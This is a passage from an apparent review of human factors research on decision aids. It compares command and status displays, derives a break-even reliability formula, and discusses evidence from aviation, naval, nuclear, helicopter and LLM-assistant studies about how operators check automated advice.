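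Suppose a display shows a pilot the instruction "retract flaps". To check this advice, the pilot has to remember that retracting the flaps is a remedy for ice on the tailplane, recall what such ice feels like, and compare that with the shaking in the cockpit. If the display shows "ice on tailplane" instead, the pilot can skip the first step, which matters because there may be only a few seconds to do the check while flying the approach.

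Working out the situation from a command is harder still if several situations call for the same action. An instruction to descend could be a response to ice, a loss of cabin pressure or another aircraft. A pilot who sees only the instruction can't tell which of these the software has detected, so doesn't know which instrument would confirm it. In the icing experiment, wing ice and tail ice had different remedies, so a pilot who knew the remedies could work out the diagnosis from the command. The experiment may therefore understate how hard it is to check commands in work with more possible faults.

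Hutchins and colleagues cite Andre and Wickens for the finding that people with a status aid did better, and they say that research on status displays shows people understand the state of a system more accurately. This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. People with a command display might try to reason backward and fail because it is difficult, or they might never try. They would sometimes be wrong either way, but they would be slower if they tried. An experimenter could distinguish the two by recording what people examined between seeing the command and acting on it, as Manzey and colleagues did with diagnoses. The remedy would depend on the result, because stating the reason next to the command might help people who were trying to check it but would do little for people who were not.

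A command display saves the crew the mental step from diagnosis to action, as Bragg and colleagues put it. Skipping that step makes a command quick to follow but also hard to check. When two aircraft are on course to collide, a pilot who hears "climb, climb" has seconds to respond and no time to work out where the two aircraft are heading. A status display would leave the pilot to decide what to do, and the right decision could come too late.

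Some designs both describe the situation and recommend an action, including the navy decision support system that Hutchins and colleagues describe. Some recent AI systems give no recommendation at all. Crocoll and Coury's results are a reason to test a combined design before assuming that it has the advantages of both.

### How reliable a command display has to be

A designer who has to choose between the two displays can put the trade-off into a formula. Let *G* be how much more an operator gains with a command display than with a status display when the software is right. Let *L* be how much more the operator loses with the command display when the software is wrong. Both must be in the same unit, such as minutes, money or injuries. If the software is right with probability *r*, the command display is better on average when

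*r* × *G* > (1 − *r*) × *L*

Moving the terms that contain *r* to one side gives *r* × (*G* + *L*) > *L*, and so

*r* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the *break-even reliability*. Below it, the status display is better on average.

Suppose a command display in a chemical plant lets controllers correct a fault two minutes sooner than a status display when the software is right. When the software is wrong, they carry out the wrong repair first and correct the fault 18 minutes later than with the status display. The command display then saves time overall only if the software is right more than 90% of the time, which is 18 / (2 + 18). Over 100 faults, the command display would save 190 minutes and lose 90 if the software was right 95% of the time. If the software was right 80% of the time, the display would save 160 minutes and lose 360, even though it would help with four faults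 out of five.

Only the ratio of *L* to *G* matters:

| Extra loss when wrong, relative to extra gain when right | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times as large | 80% |
| 9 times as large | 90% |
| 99 times as large | 99% |

By this reasoning, Sarter and Schroeder's condition of perfect reliability is too strict as a general rule. A command display that is 95% reliable can be worth having if a wrong command does only a few times as much harm as a right one does good. Their advice makes more sense for the fields they had in mind, such as space flight and medicine, where following a command might save only a minute but might kill someone if the command is wrong.

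The same formula also compares an aid with no aid. In the icing experiment, pilots stalled 12 percentage points less often with accurate information than without an aid, and 59 points more often with inaccurate information. The break-even reliability is therefore 59 / (12 + 59), or about 83%. At the experiment's 70% accuracy, an aid would raise the average stall rate from 30% to about 39%, even though its information was accurate most of the time. This estimate is rough because it combines the two displays and assumes that the charted rates would stay the same at other levels of accuracy.

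Time pressure affects only *G* and *L* in the formula, and it can change both during a single flight. Skipping the diagnosis gains a pilot little at cruising altitude with an hour of fuel left, but it may gain a great deal close to the ground. A single average for the whole flight would hide this difference. A designer could estimate the break-even point for each phase and show a command only in phases where the software was reliable enough. But pilots would then have to cope with a display that switched between describing the situation and giving commands, which the formula doesn't account for.

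Learning is a more serious complication, since it makes *L* depend on *r*. The 2007 targeting experiment suggests that people may check an aid less as it becomes more reliable. Each remaining error would then do more damage, and the break-even point would rise with the reliability. Suppose the chemical plant improves its software from 85% to 92%, and the controllers respond by checking less, so that *L* rises from 18 minutes to 38. The break-even point would then be 38 / 40, or 95%, and the better software would still be below it. A designer who had measured *L* only with the old software would not anticipate this. Years of following commands could also leave operators less able to choose an action themselves.

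The formula also uses one value of *r* for both displays. In practice, a command can be wrong even when the diagnosis behind it is right, because the rule that turns the diagnosis into a command doesn't suit the circumstances. The crew of Qantas Flight 32 had this problem with some of the actions their monitoring display listed. If an aid's diagnoses and its rules were each right 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, the diagnosis and the rule would both be right only about 90% of the time.

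Finally, someone has to know *r*, the aid's reliability. If an aid has been right in each of its first 29 cases, a designer can be about 95% confident that its reliability is above 90%, provided that the cases are independent and typical of future ones. The same confidence in a reliability above 99% requires 299 cases without an error. Serious icing encounters, engine failures and reactor emergencies are rare, so a designer would have to collect most of those cases in a simulator. An overall figure is also a poor guide to whether the advice is right in a particular case. The cockpit proposed by Bragg and colleagues included a continuously updated display of the software's reliability, which would give pilots a reason to follow the advice in some cases and question it in others.

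### Results across 18 experiments

If status displays do less harm when the software fails, the same should be true in other kinds of work. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues covered 18 experiments that each compared at least two *degrees of automation*. By their definition, a system has a higher degree of automation if it takes over a later stage of the work, such as choosing the action, or does more of the work within a stage.

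The researchers expected more automation to help people while it worked but leave them worse off when it failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.) In the meta-analysis, the researchers measured the effect with Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (the same order). They calculated tau for each experiment and averaged the results.

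| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Operators' ratings of their workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

*Situation awareness* means knowing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. The researchers counted wrong decisions caused by following bad advice as a sign of poor situation awareness, so the last row is the most relevant to status and command displays. In that row, five experiments found less awareness with more automation, four found no effect and two found more awareness.

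The researchers then looked separately at six experiments in which the less automated system only analysed information and the more automated one also selected an action. These included the experiments by Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues. The trade-off was much steeper in these six, with an average correlation of +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance after it broke down. The researchers concluded that the step from analysing information to selecting an action is a critical boundary. They suggest that people understand a situation better when they choose the action themselves, much as they remember words better when they have produced them than when they have only read them.

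The figure of −0.90 is based on little data, so it supports status displays less strongly than its size suggests. Judging by the correlations for the individual experiments, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, with results of −0.82 and −1. Both came from Manzey's laboratory in Berlin. The researchers also thought of this comparison after seeing the main results, so it is better used to form a hypothesis than to draw a conclusion.

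A breakdown is also a different problem from bad advice. After a breakdown, the operator has to do the job by hand, whereas an operator given bad advice has to notice that it is wrong. The space-capsule experiment, reported in one of the two Berlin papers, measured both. It provides much of the evidence for the boundary for breakdowns, but it showed no sign of one for wrong advice. People whose software also listed or carried out the repairs followed a wrong diagnosis about as often as people who received only the diagnosis, though groups of 14 are too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

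The diagnosis may have caused most of the harm, which would explain the results. Once participants had accepted that a particular valve had failed, they had little left to decide about the repair, so it made little difference whether the software told them what to do. Where people who agreed on the diagnosis could still choose different actions, a command would add more to the diagnosis and could do more harm of its own. The meta-analysis can't test this idea because none of its experiments compared a strong form of analysis, such as one definite diagnosis, with a weak form of advice, such as a list of possible actions, though a designer might well have to choose between the two.

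The averages have other limits. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the researchers ranked conditions as different only when an experiment had found a statistically significant difference. A large effect in a small experiment could therefore count as a tie. The participants in all but four of the experiments were students, although the researchers found no sign that the results differed for experts.

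### The dispute over nuclear plant crews

Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that such results would carry over to professionals in complex plants. They had explained why in an earlier reply to another researcher, Kaber. They agree with the sociologist Charles Perrow that simple and complex technologies differ in kind, and they regard the behaviour of complex systems as essentially unpredictable. They would therefore rather base design principles on observations of complex work than deduce them from simple tasks. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, had defended the trade-off model, arguing that some simplifications and additions would address part of Kaber's concern about its use in design.

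*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) then tested the model with licensed operating crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the model predicts. The expected effects on workload and performance during failures did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model "has little to offer designers" of complex systems.

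Wickens and colleagues, three of whom had co-written the meta-analysis, published a reply in the same issue of the journal. Their most important objection was that the experiment had a valve in the plant fail to close, while the procedure system kept working correctly. A working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and more help might be better. A test of the lumberjack effect would have required the procedure system itself to stop working, suggest a wrong step or leave out something critical.

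This objection means the experiment can't settle the choice between status and command displays, because that choice depends on what happens when the software is wrong. The crews never received wrong advice, so the experiment provides no estimate of *L* in the break-even formula. It also provides no clear estimate of *G* because, as Wickens and colleagues point out, it didn't measure routine performance.

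They also question how Jamieson and Skraaning measured situation awareness. The operators judged how important various plant readings were at a given moment. A well-trained operator might know from general experience of the plant that the state of a valve is important, without knowing whether the valve is open. The measure shows whether operators know which readings to look at, which is part of what a good display should encourage, but not whether they looked at them.

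The remaining objections are weaker on their own. Eight crews in each ordering of the conditions may have been too few to reveal a difference in failure performance, and Wickens and colleagues would have liked the paper to report its statistical power. They also think Jamieson and Skraaning too readily dismissed the crews' ratings of how far the automation had left them out of the loop, which followed the trend the model predicts. But operators' impressions are weak evidence about their performance, as the trust ratings in the capsule experiment showed.

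Jamieson and Skraaning were right that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and their critics accept this. Wickens and colleagues say it is still an open question whether their model applies to complex work. They do not claim that the nuclear experiment supports the model, and they call for more experiments of the same kind.

In another nuclear experiment, Tao (2021) tested emergency operating procedures and found that a high level of automation gave good performance with less mental workload but reduced operators' situation awareness. The other experiment on computerised procedures, which used planned tests, found that automation made operators more aware. The type of procedure may explain the difference, because an operator who has time to follow each automated step may learn more from it than one who is trying to keep up.

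Sarter and Schroeder's study of 27 pilots is still better evidence of how professionals respond to wrong advice than any of the studies of nuclear crews. A comparable plant experiment would give licensed crews either the procedure system's diagnosis or the next step it recommends, make both wrong on the same few occasions, and record which plant readings the crews opened before they acted.

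## Combining evidence from several sources in one display

A status display helps only if the operator sees the evidence that matters. Some of the flight-planning pilots overlooked the headwinds, which an integrated display would have shown in the same view as the storm.

Combining evidence in one display should also make cross-checking faster. Suppose a decision aid is wrong in 2% of cases, a check always reveals the error, and catching an error saves 20 minutes. Checking then saves an average of 24 seconds per recommendation (2% of 20 minutes). An operator who needs 40 seconds to collect the evidence from three screens spends more time checking than it saves, and so has some reason to stop. If a single display cuts the check to 10 seconds, checking saves time overall, even though the aid's reliability hasn't changed.

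A single view can also show where sources disagree without relying on the operator's memory. People lose track of details under pressure. In simulator tests of US Navy teams with their existing equipment, officers confused aircraft numbers such as 7003 and 7033, misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and connected past events with the wrong aircraft (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996, *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*).

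### Two design principles

The psychologists Christopher Wickens and Melody Carswell developed the *proximity compatibility principle*, which holds that information needed for one judgement belongs close together. Close can mean side by side, on the same scale, in the same colour or merged into one shape. For example, a pilot judging whether an airport is within reach needs the fuel left on arrival next to the minimum allowed. The principle also holds that values the operator has to read individually are better kept apart.

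*Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays* (Coury and Boulette, 1992) describes a 1989 experiment in which people had to identify the state of a system from four readings, shown either as numbers or combined into a polygon. When the readings pointed clearly to one state, people answered faster with the polygon. When they had to ignore some uninformative readings, they answered more slowly with the polygon than with the numbers, apparently because the polygon's parts were hard to pick out. Response times with the numbers hardly changed.

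Coury and Boulette then trained 20 people on the same task and cut the time available to as little as a quarter of what each person had needed in training. The display format and the ambiguity of the readings both affected how people coped with the time limit. A merged shape therefore suits an operator who wants to confirm quickly that everything is normal, but is less suitable for finding the one reading that contradicts a recommendation, which cross-checking often involves.

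Ecological interface design, which Vicente and Rasmussen set out in 1992, starts from the limits on what the operator can do. *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight* (Friesen, Borst and colleagues, 2022) explains that such a display makes these limits easy to see and leaves the decision to the operator. Some limits are physical, such as terrain or bad weather, and others are procedural, such as a minimum safe altitude.

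In a diversion, such a display might draw a line around the area that the aircraft can reach with enough fuel in reserve. The pilot would see which airports were inside the line and which were close to it. If the aircraft was leaking fuel, the area would shrink, and the pilot would easily see, without calculating, when a recommended airport was no longer inside it. A table of fuel figures contains much the same information, but the pilot has to work out which airports the figures rule out.

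### The Navy's TADMUS display

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board, after its commander judged the aircraft to be a threat. In 1987, the commander of another American warship, the USS *Stark*, had decided that an approaching aircraft was not a threat, and members of his crew died in the attack that followed. In *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) say these incidents prompted the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme. The two commanders made opposite mistakes, so a display that only made officers more reluctant to fire would have made the first mistake less likely and the second more likely.

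The officers have to judge each *contact*, an aircraft or vessel the ship has detected. With full data, they would use about twelve variables, and two or three are rarely enough to judge a contact. Officers generally don't regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and worry more about one below 10,000 feet, but many aircraft fly in between. An aircraft that slows down at low altitude may be doing so to get a better fix on its target or for an innocent reason.

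The TADMUS team built a decision support system for the ship's commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who make these judgements together. The team decided that the software should not filter the data or make the decision. Earlier research had found that 87% of the information exchanges in situation assessment involved matching events to past experience, and another 12% involved constructing an explanation for events that didn't fit a familiar pattern. Most parts of the display therefore support quick recognition, and one supports explanation.

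The *track history* plots a contact's altitude against its distance from the ship. It shows the path so far, replays it whenever an officer selects the contact, and marks the reach of the contact's weapons and the ship's. An officer can see that an aircraft has been descending for several minutes without having to compare its current altitude with a remembered one. An earlier design had separate graphs for altitude, speed and range, and users clicked to switch between them. Rummel showed that design to experienced officers for *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System* (1995).

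The *response manager* sits directly below the track history. It has a bar for each planned action, such as issuing a warning or preparing a defence, and the ends of the bar mark the earliest and latest points at which the action would be effective. A pointer shows where the contact is now, and colours distinguish completed actions from those still to do. The two modules share the pointer and a distance scale, so an officer can look straight down from the contact's behaviour to the actions planned in response. Each bar names an action, as a command display would, and its position on the scale shows the reason for that action.

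The *priority list* is meant to counter fixation on a single contact. The version the team tested ranked ten contacts and gave the next action and latest alert for each. A later version, DSS-2, replaced the list with a row of buttons, with the most urgent contact on the left. Each button shows the contact's identity and movements, so officers can follow the most critical contacts without opening anything. The buttons change places when the ranking changes, and Morrison and colleagues expected this movement to draw officers away from a single contact or task, but tests of DSS-2 were still under way. The movement also depends on a ranking algorithm that they call fairly simple, and if it ranks a dangerous contact too low, that contact's button doesn't move.

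The last module, *basis for assessment*, lists the evidence for the software's assessment of a contact, the evidence against it, and the assumptions an officer has to make to accept it. Officers can also look at the alternative assessment. For an aircraft that is descending towards the ship along a commercial air route and does not answer radio warnings, the panel might contain the following:

| Assessment | Evidence for | Evidence against | Assumption |
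|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Descending towards the ship, no reply to warnings | On a commercial air route | It carries a weapon |
| Not a threat | On a commercial air route | Descending towards the ship, no reply to warnings | Its radio cannot receive the warnings |

The assumptions column is the most useful for a cross-check because it shows the officer what to find out next, more specifically than an instruction to verify the assessment would. To check whether the aircraft carries a weapon, for instance, the commander could send a friendly aircraft to look at it.

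The panel is also meant to reduce *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief. Hutchins and colleagues cite a 1988 study in which Army intelligence analysts showed less of this bias when their displays explicitly showed the uncertainty about enemy positions. But because the panel draws on the same data as the software's assessment, it can show that the evidence for a threat is weak but can't supply evidence the software never had. The method behind it also assumes a fixed set of possible conclusions, so it would be less help with a contact that fitted none of them.

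### How the naval teams performed

Eight expert Navy teams tried the prototype in a simulated combat centre. They worked under time pressure through four peacekeeping missions with many contacts, several of them highly ambiguous. Each team had the prototype alongside its usual displays in two missions and only the usual displays in the other two. The researchers varied the order.

At set points, the researchers asked each team which contacts mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. With the prototype, teams named significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through the missions. Late in the missions the difference was not significant, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious by then. Naming them earlier still helps, because it gives a commander more choices.

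Teams with the prototype were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive actions against imminent threats. They warned contacts or directed radar at them about as often as without it. Morrison and colleagues suggest that commanders who understood the situation better may have chosen to avoid provocative steps. That is plausible, but the rates would also be similar if the display had no influence on those decisions.

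Observers checked once a minute whether the officers were attending to the prototype, and they were in 66% of the samples. The teams' messages to each other are better evidence that they used its contents, because the clarifications that became less common were mainly about things it displayed. About a fifth of the messages clarified something, such as which contact an officer meant or how high it was flying. With the prototype, these messages were less likely to concern speed and altitude, electronic signals, or the identity and relative position of contacts. The prototype gave little or no help with where a contact was on the map or how it had responded to a warning, and messages about those were as common as before.

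This supports integration as a way of keeping a team informed, but it is much weaker evidence that integration helps people catch a machine's mistakes. The paper reports no condition in which the software's assessment was deliberately wrong, so the experiment doesn't show whether officers would have noticed the error. The prototype also took its data directly from the program that generated the missions, whereas at sea the data would come from sensors that can fail or be jammed.

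The researchers also lacked the resources to test the modules separately. Officers spent most of their time on the track history, the response manager and a summary of the selected contact's current data. They used the evidence panel less, though they rated it a substantial help when data conflicted and they had time to read it. This panel, the module most like a cross-check, may therefore have contributed little to the results. The averages may also obscure differences in how officers worked. Rummel had sorted the officers who reviewed the early designs into "analysts", "validaters" and "reluctant users".

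Hutchins and colleagues note that the prototype let an officer see details of an aircraft's radar by moving the cursor, without calling the specialist who monitors electronic signals. This saves time for both of them, but the officer misses the specialist's independent opinion, which could include a warning that the signal looks odd. The experiment counted the conversations that the display saved but did not measure whether any of them would have raised useful doubts.

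### A suggested route or a picture of the options

Friesen and colleagues at Delft University of Technology compared a recommendation directly with a display of the limits. Eight helicopter pilots in a simulator flew to a series of targets, avoiding bad weather and using as little reserve fuel as possible. They tried three displays:

- The *baseline display* was a map of the helicopter, the targets and the weather.
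- The *advisory display* added the shortest safe route with no more than one turn.
- The *constraint-based display*, which drew on ecological interface design, shaded every point where a single turn would give a safe route. It also drew ellipses to show how much distance each turning point would add.

The ellipses rely on a simple property. If the target is *D* kilometres away, all the turning points on one ellipse satisfy

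distance from helicopter to turning point + distance from turning point to target = *D* + *k*

where *k* is the extra distance, from 1 to 4 kilometres. With a target 10 kilometres away, for example, turning at the halfway point adds 1 kilometre if the pilot goes about 2.3 kilometres to the side, and 4 kilometres if the pilot goes about 4.9 kilometres to the side. A pilot can compare a route to the left of a storm with one to the right by seeing which ellipse each turning point lies on.

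The researchers then created two situations that the software could not handle. In one, the best route passed through a gap between two areas of bad weather and needed two turns, but the software evaluated only routes with one. In the other, new weather appeared on the map but was not included in the software's calculations, so the suggested route ran through it. Some of the shaded turning points were also unsafe, although the ellipses were still correct. The table shows how many pilots chose the best route or, with the new weather, the shorter way around it.

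| Situation | Baseline | Advisory | Constraint-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best route needs two turns | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Software ignores new weather | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Both | 14 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

The difference between displays was statistically significant for the two-turn route, but not for the new weather after a correction for the number of tests. None of the pilots followed the advice into the new weather, so they had all noticed that it was wrong. But half of them went around the weather on the side that the advice had favoured, which was the longer way. They had rejected the recommendation but still used it as their starting point, much as the pilots in the flight-planning experiment fell back on the computer's eastern route.

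The advice was useful when the software's assumptions held. On the course without new weather, pilots using the advisory display never overestimated how far their fuel would take them, but they did so four times with the baseline display and five times with the constraint-based one. Pilots also preferred the advisory display overall and rated it highly even for flights on which its route was visibly wrong. A manufacturer that relied on pilots' preferences would probably choose the display that led to the worst decisions in unusual situations.

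The experiment is stronger evidence against the recommendation than for the constraint-based display, which did no better than a plain map. The baseline pilots got 14 of 16 decisions right, so there was little room for improvement, and a harder problem might have shown a benefit. But pilots said the ellipses were hard to learn and took a lot of work to use correctly. They were also flying the helicopter by hand, which left them little attention for a complicated display.

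### How a combined picture can mislead

The most familiar problem is *clutter*. Each source may be useful, but together they can hide the one that matters. The TADMUS designers tiled their modules so that no window covered another, and muted the colours of the map. Officers still found the mostly textual parts, especially the list of alerts, less easy to use. The proximity principle can help designers decide what to leave out, since a source that doesn't bear on the judgement doesn't need to be in the same view. But designers would have to know in advance what the judgement will be, and in an unusual emergency the operator may need a source they left out.

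Faulty sensors cause a less visible problem, because a combined display can make one bad reading look like several good ones. In the naval system, a false distance for a contact would appear in the summary, distort the track history and move the pointer in the response manager. It could also change the contact's priority and the evidence listed for the assessment. An officer would then see five parts of the display that agreed. If five independent sensors were each wrong 5% of the time, all five would be wrong at once only about 3 times in 10 million, whereas five panels that depend on one such sensor would all be wrong 5% of the time.

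A designer can reduce this risk by showing where each reading came from and how old it is. DSS-2 did part of this by greying out old data and showing the age of each alert. This helps operators spot outdated readings, but a fresh reading from a broken sensor looks just like a good one, so they still need to check it against a source that does not depend on that sensor.

Some displays also contain conclusions that look like data. The tested version of the naval system had a module that compared a contact with typical threats and non-threats. Coloured squares showed whether each reading fitted the pattern, and officers could point at a square to see the actual value. Rummel had also shown officers a version that plotted altitude against speed and outlined the regions typical of helicopters, airliners and fighters. That plot shows when a contact lies just inside the region for fighters. A square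 has the same colour whether the contact is at the edge of the range or in the middle, because the software has already applied a threshold. Officers did not much like the squares or use them as intended, and the team dropped the module from DSS-2. Morrison and colleagues do not say whether the hidden thresholds were the reason.

Even on a display with no colours or scores, software has to match a contact's altitude and radio signal to the same aircraft before it can plot them side by side. Officers in the early tests sometimes got this match wrong themselves. When software makes the same mistake, the screen shows a single record with nothing to suggest that it describes two aircraft.

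### Showing how sure the software is

A designer might keep the software's conclusion and show how confident the software is, so that operators know when to look further. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tested several ways of doing this. Participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. The aid gave its answer and the strength of its evidence, shown as a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating. In a third experiment, the aid stated its confidence in words, with or without a visual scale.

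In theory, participants could have weighted the aid's judgement and their own by the strength of each. Suppose the aid reports blue with 93% confidence, which is odds of about 13 to 1, and the participant is 80% confident that the colour is orange, which is odds of 4 to 1 the other way. If their errors are independent and both colours are equally likely at the start, the combined odds are 13.3 / 4, or about 3.3 to 1 in favour of blue, so the best answer is blue with only 77% confidence. Participants fell well short of this kind of standard, and the format of the aid's output made little difference.

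Bartlett and McCarley conclude that changing the format is unlikely to improve such decisions dramatically. Their result applies most directly to displays that restate a conclusion, because none of their formats gave participants a new source of evidence, as the naval track history did, or showed why the aid might be wrong. The finding is a warning to designers who hope that a better confidence score can replace a cross-check.

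Placing the aid's answer within the evidence may not help much either. In *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett had people judge quickly whether a bar was long or short. Some displays added an automated judgement, some a line marking the boundary between long and short, and some both. Both kinds of support made people better at telling the bars apart. But once response time was taken into account, people were less efficient with the automated aid than without it, and adding the line to the aid did not make them faster. Performance also depended strongly on which display people had used first. Judging a bar is much simpler than reading a ship's tactical picture, but the experiment shows that an integrated aid can improve accuracy and still take extra time, which a busy operator may not have.

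### Dashboards and conversational assistants

A newer way to combine sources is to let a language model read them and answer questions. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, compared such an assistant with a conventional *dashboard*, a screen of charts, tables and filters. They gave one of the two tools to each of 134 people who make decisions in manufacturing and related industries. Both tools gave access to the same simulated factory data, including machine signals, alarms and maintenance records. Participants completed three tasks, each of which required combining more information than the last.

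| Task | Accuracy with assistant | Accuracy with dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% | 86% |
| Middle | 87% | 83% |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% |

Averaged over the three tasks, accuracy did not differ significantly between the assistant and the dashboard. The assistant's advantage in accuracy shrank significantly from the easiest task to the hardest, where the dashboard's small lead could be due to chance. People found the work less demanding with the assistant, but this difference was less than half as large in the hardest task as in the easiest. The assistant saved time mainly on the less demanding tasks, and participants were no more willing to act on its information alone.

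The proximity principle offers one explanation. A dashboard keeps several readings in view, whereas an assistant gives them one answer at a time. One answer is enough for a simple question, but for a harder one the user has to remember earlier answers, compare them with later ones and decide whether to believe figures whose source isn't shown. Figliè and colleagues predicted this pattern for similar reasons, but their main measures don't show what people remembered or checked. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

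The assistant used GPT-4o, a 2024 model far behind those available in late 2026. A current model would probably answer more of the hardest questions correctly. That would make people who accepted its answers more accurate, but it would not make the answers easier to check. Figliè and colleagues recommend a combined design that lets people ask a question in words and still see an overview and the evidence behind the answer. For example, an assistant that attributed a fault to a worn bearing could show the vibration chart and the maintenance record next to its reply. The user would still have to look beyond the two items the assistant had chosen to find evidence against that diagnosis.

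## Directing attention to information, and what the cues leave unseen

An attention cue shows operators where to look and lets them decide what they have found. A symbol flashing beside an official notice can't mislead a pilot about what the notice says, as a recommendation might. But software still chooses which notice to flag, and the pilot may then give less attention to the others.

Attention management has three steps. First, the software estimates which items currently matter most, for example from their urgency and the likelihood of a fault. It then chooses a signal, such as a highlight, a tone or a vibration. Finally, the operator notices the signal and decides whether to leave the current task. Each step can go wrong. The software may rank the items badly, the signal may be too faint or too intrusive, and the operator may switch at a bad moment or not at all.

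### Signals that people can judge while they work

A buzzer signals that something has happened, but not whether it matters, so operators have to stop and look. In *Graded and Multimodal Interruption Cueing in Support of Preattentive Reference*, Sarter describes this as a paradox because people have to interrupt a task to find out whether they should have interrupted it.

Interruptions can be dangerous. After the engine fire alert on American Airlines Flight 1400, the pilots broke off the fire checklist several times for other tasks, such as telling the flight attendants that the aircraft was returning to St. Louis. According to Mosier and colleagues, accident investigators found that delays in critical steps, such as cutting off fuel to the burning engine, contributed to the failures of other systems.

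In 1995, the human factors researcher David Woods set out three criteria for signals that avoid the paradox. Operators should be able to pick up the signal while they carry on with other work. It should carry some information about what the interruption means and how significant it is. Operators should also be able to evaluate it without focusing on it. For instance, a tone whose pitch rises with urgency might let a pilot reading a checklist judge whether to stop.

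Sarter also summarises Latorella's scheme for how people respond to an interruption. In the table, a pilot is working through a checklist when a signal announces a new notice about the destination airport.

| Latorella's term | What the pilot does |
|---|---|
| Oblivious dismissal | Misses the signal |
| Unintentional dismissal | Notices the signal but misjudges what it means |
| Preemptive integration | Drops the checklist at once to deal with the notice |
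| Intentional dismissal | Understands the signal and decides to leave the notice |
| Intentional integration | Understands the signal and fits the notice in with the checklist |

Only the last two responses are desirable, and both require the pilot to know what the signal means. An experimenter who recorded only whether the pilot opened the notice could not tell a pilot who sensibly left it unopened from one who missed the signal.

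In *Using Informative Peripheral Visual and Tactile Cues to Support Task*, Hameed, Ferris and colleagues (2009) tested signals designed to meet Woods's criteria. Thirty engineering students checked sums on a screen, and in half the trials a simulated water system also needed attention. In one version, one of three circles near the sums flashed. In another, one of three devices on a glove vibrated. In both, the signal's position showed which part of the system needed attention, its length showed how long the job would take, and its pulse rate showed the job's importance. A third version displayed only an exclamation mark over a clock icon, which gave no information about the job.

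Participants detected 99.2% of both the flashing circles and the vibrations, but only 83.3% of the exclamation marks. This doesn't show that information makes a signal easier to notice, because the informative signals were also more conspicuous. The researchers had told participants to switch at once for important jobs, never to switch for unimportant ones, and to use their own judgement for those in between. Participants switched for 93.1% of the important jobs, 46.9% of the middle ones and 1.3% of the unimportant ones, so they were able to use the signal to decide whether to switch before they looked at the job itself.

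However, people can read only a limited amount of information from one signal. Participants identified the position correctly 95.1% of the time, the importance 88.2% and the duration 83.1%, but they got all three right only 70.7% of the time, close to the 70% expected from multiplying the three rates. If a designer added a fourth property that people read correctly 85% of the time, people would probably understand the whole signal only about 60% of the time. The experimenters also decided how important each job was, so the signal always showed the correct importance. In a cockpit, the software would have to estimate it.

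A signal can show how uncertain its estimate is. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed *likelihood alarms*, which might tell an operator that a failure is possible, probable or certain. According to Sarter, these help operators under heavy workload decide whether and when to interrupt their work more effectively than on-off alarms do. She also describes a 2004 driving simulation by Lee and colleagues, in which collision warnings that grew stronger with the danger gave drivers a larger safety margin and led to fewer inappropriate responses to needless warnings.

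These results look more promising than those of Bartlett and McCarley, who found that showing the strength of an aid's evidence did little to improve people's judgements of coloured dots. The type of decision may explain the difference. Their participants had to weigh the aid's answer against their own, which requires fairly exact use of the numbers. An operator deciding whether to look at a gauge needs only a rough idea of urgency, and can then read the gauge.

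Designers also have to choose which sense the signal should use. In an experiment with 48 people on an air traffic control task, participants who automatically received information about the urgency and type of waiting tasks controlled traffic better. But the information was visual, so they had to look away from the traffic briefly to read it. Sarter therefore recommends wider use of touch, which leaves the eyes free. In *Optimizing Multimodal Alarm Design for Attention Allocation in Discrete Monitoring Tasks* (2025), Cun, Fan and colleagues compared six kinds of alarm, from purely visual to a combination of sight, sound and touch, at four levels of workload.

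### Choosing which robot needs attention

A well-designed signal helps little if the software directs attention to the wrong things. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, studied this problem with simulated search-and-rescue robots. Each operator had eight minutes to send robots into a building to collect 22 objects and bring them out. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end. Operators could deal with only one robot at a time, so they had to keep choosing which to help next.

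In a first experiment, 16 people worked with two, four, six and eight robots. They scored best with four to six. With eight, they could have left two robots idle, but most sent in too many and spent the last minute trying to get them out.

The researchers then tried to find a better way to divide the operator's attention. They grouped the robots by what they needed, such as a new destination or help picking up an object, and looked for the best order of priority for each minute. With 24 possible orders for each of eight minutes, there were 24<sup>8</sup>, or about 110 billion, plans, and a search algorithm picked out a good one. Their model predicted that people with eight robots would score nearly three points more by following that plan.

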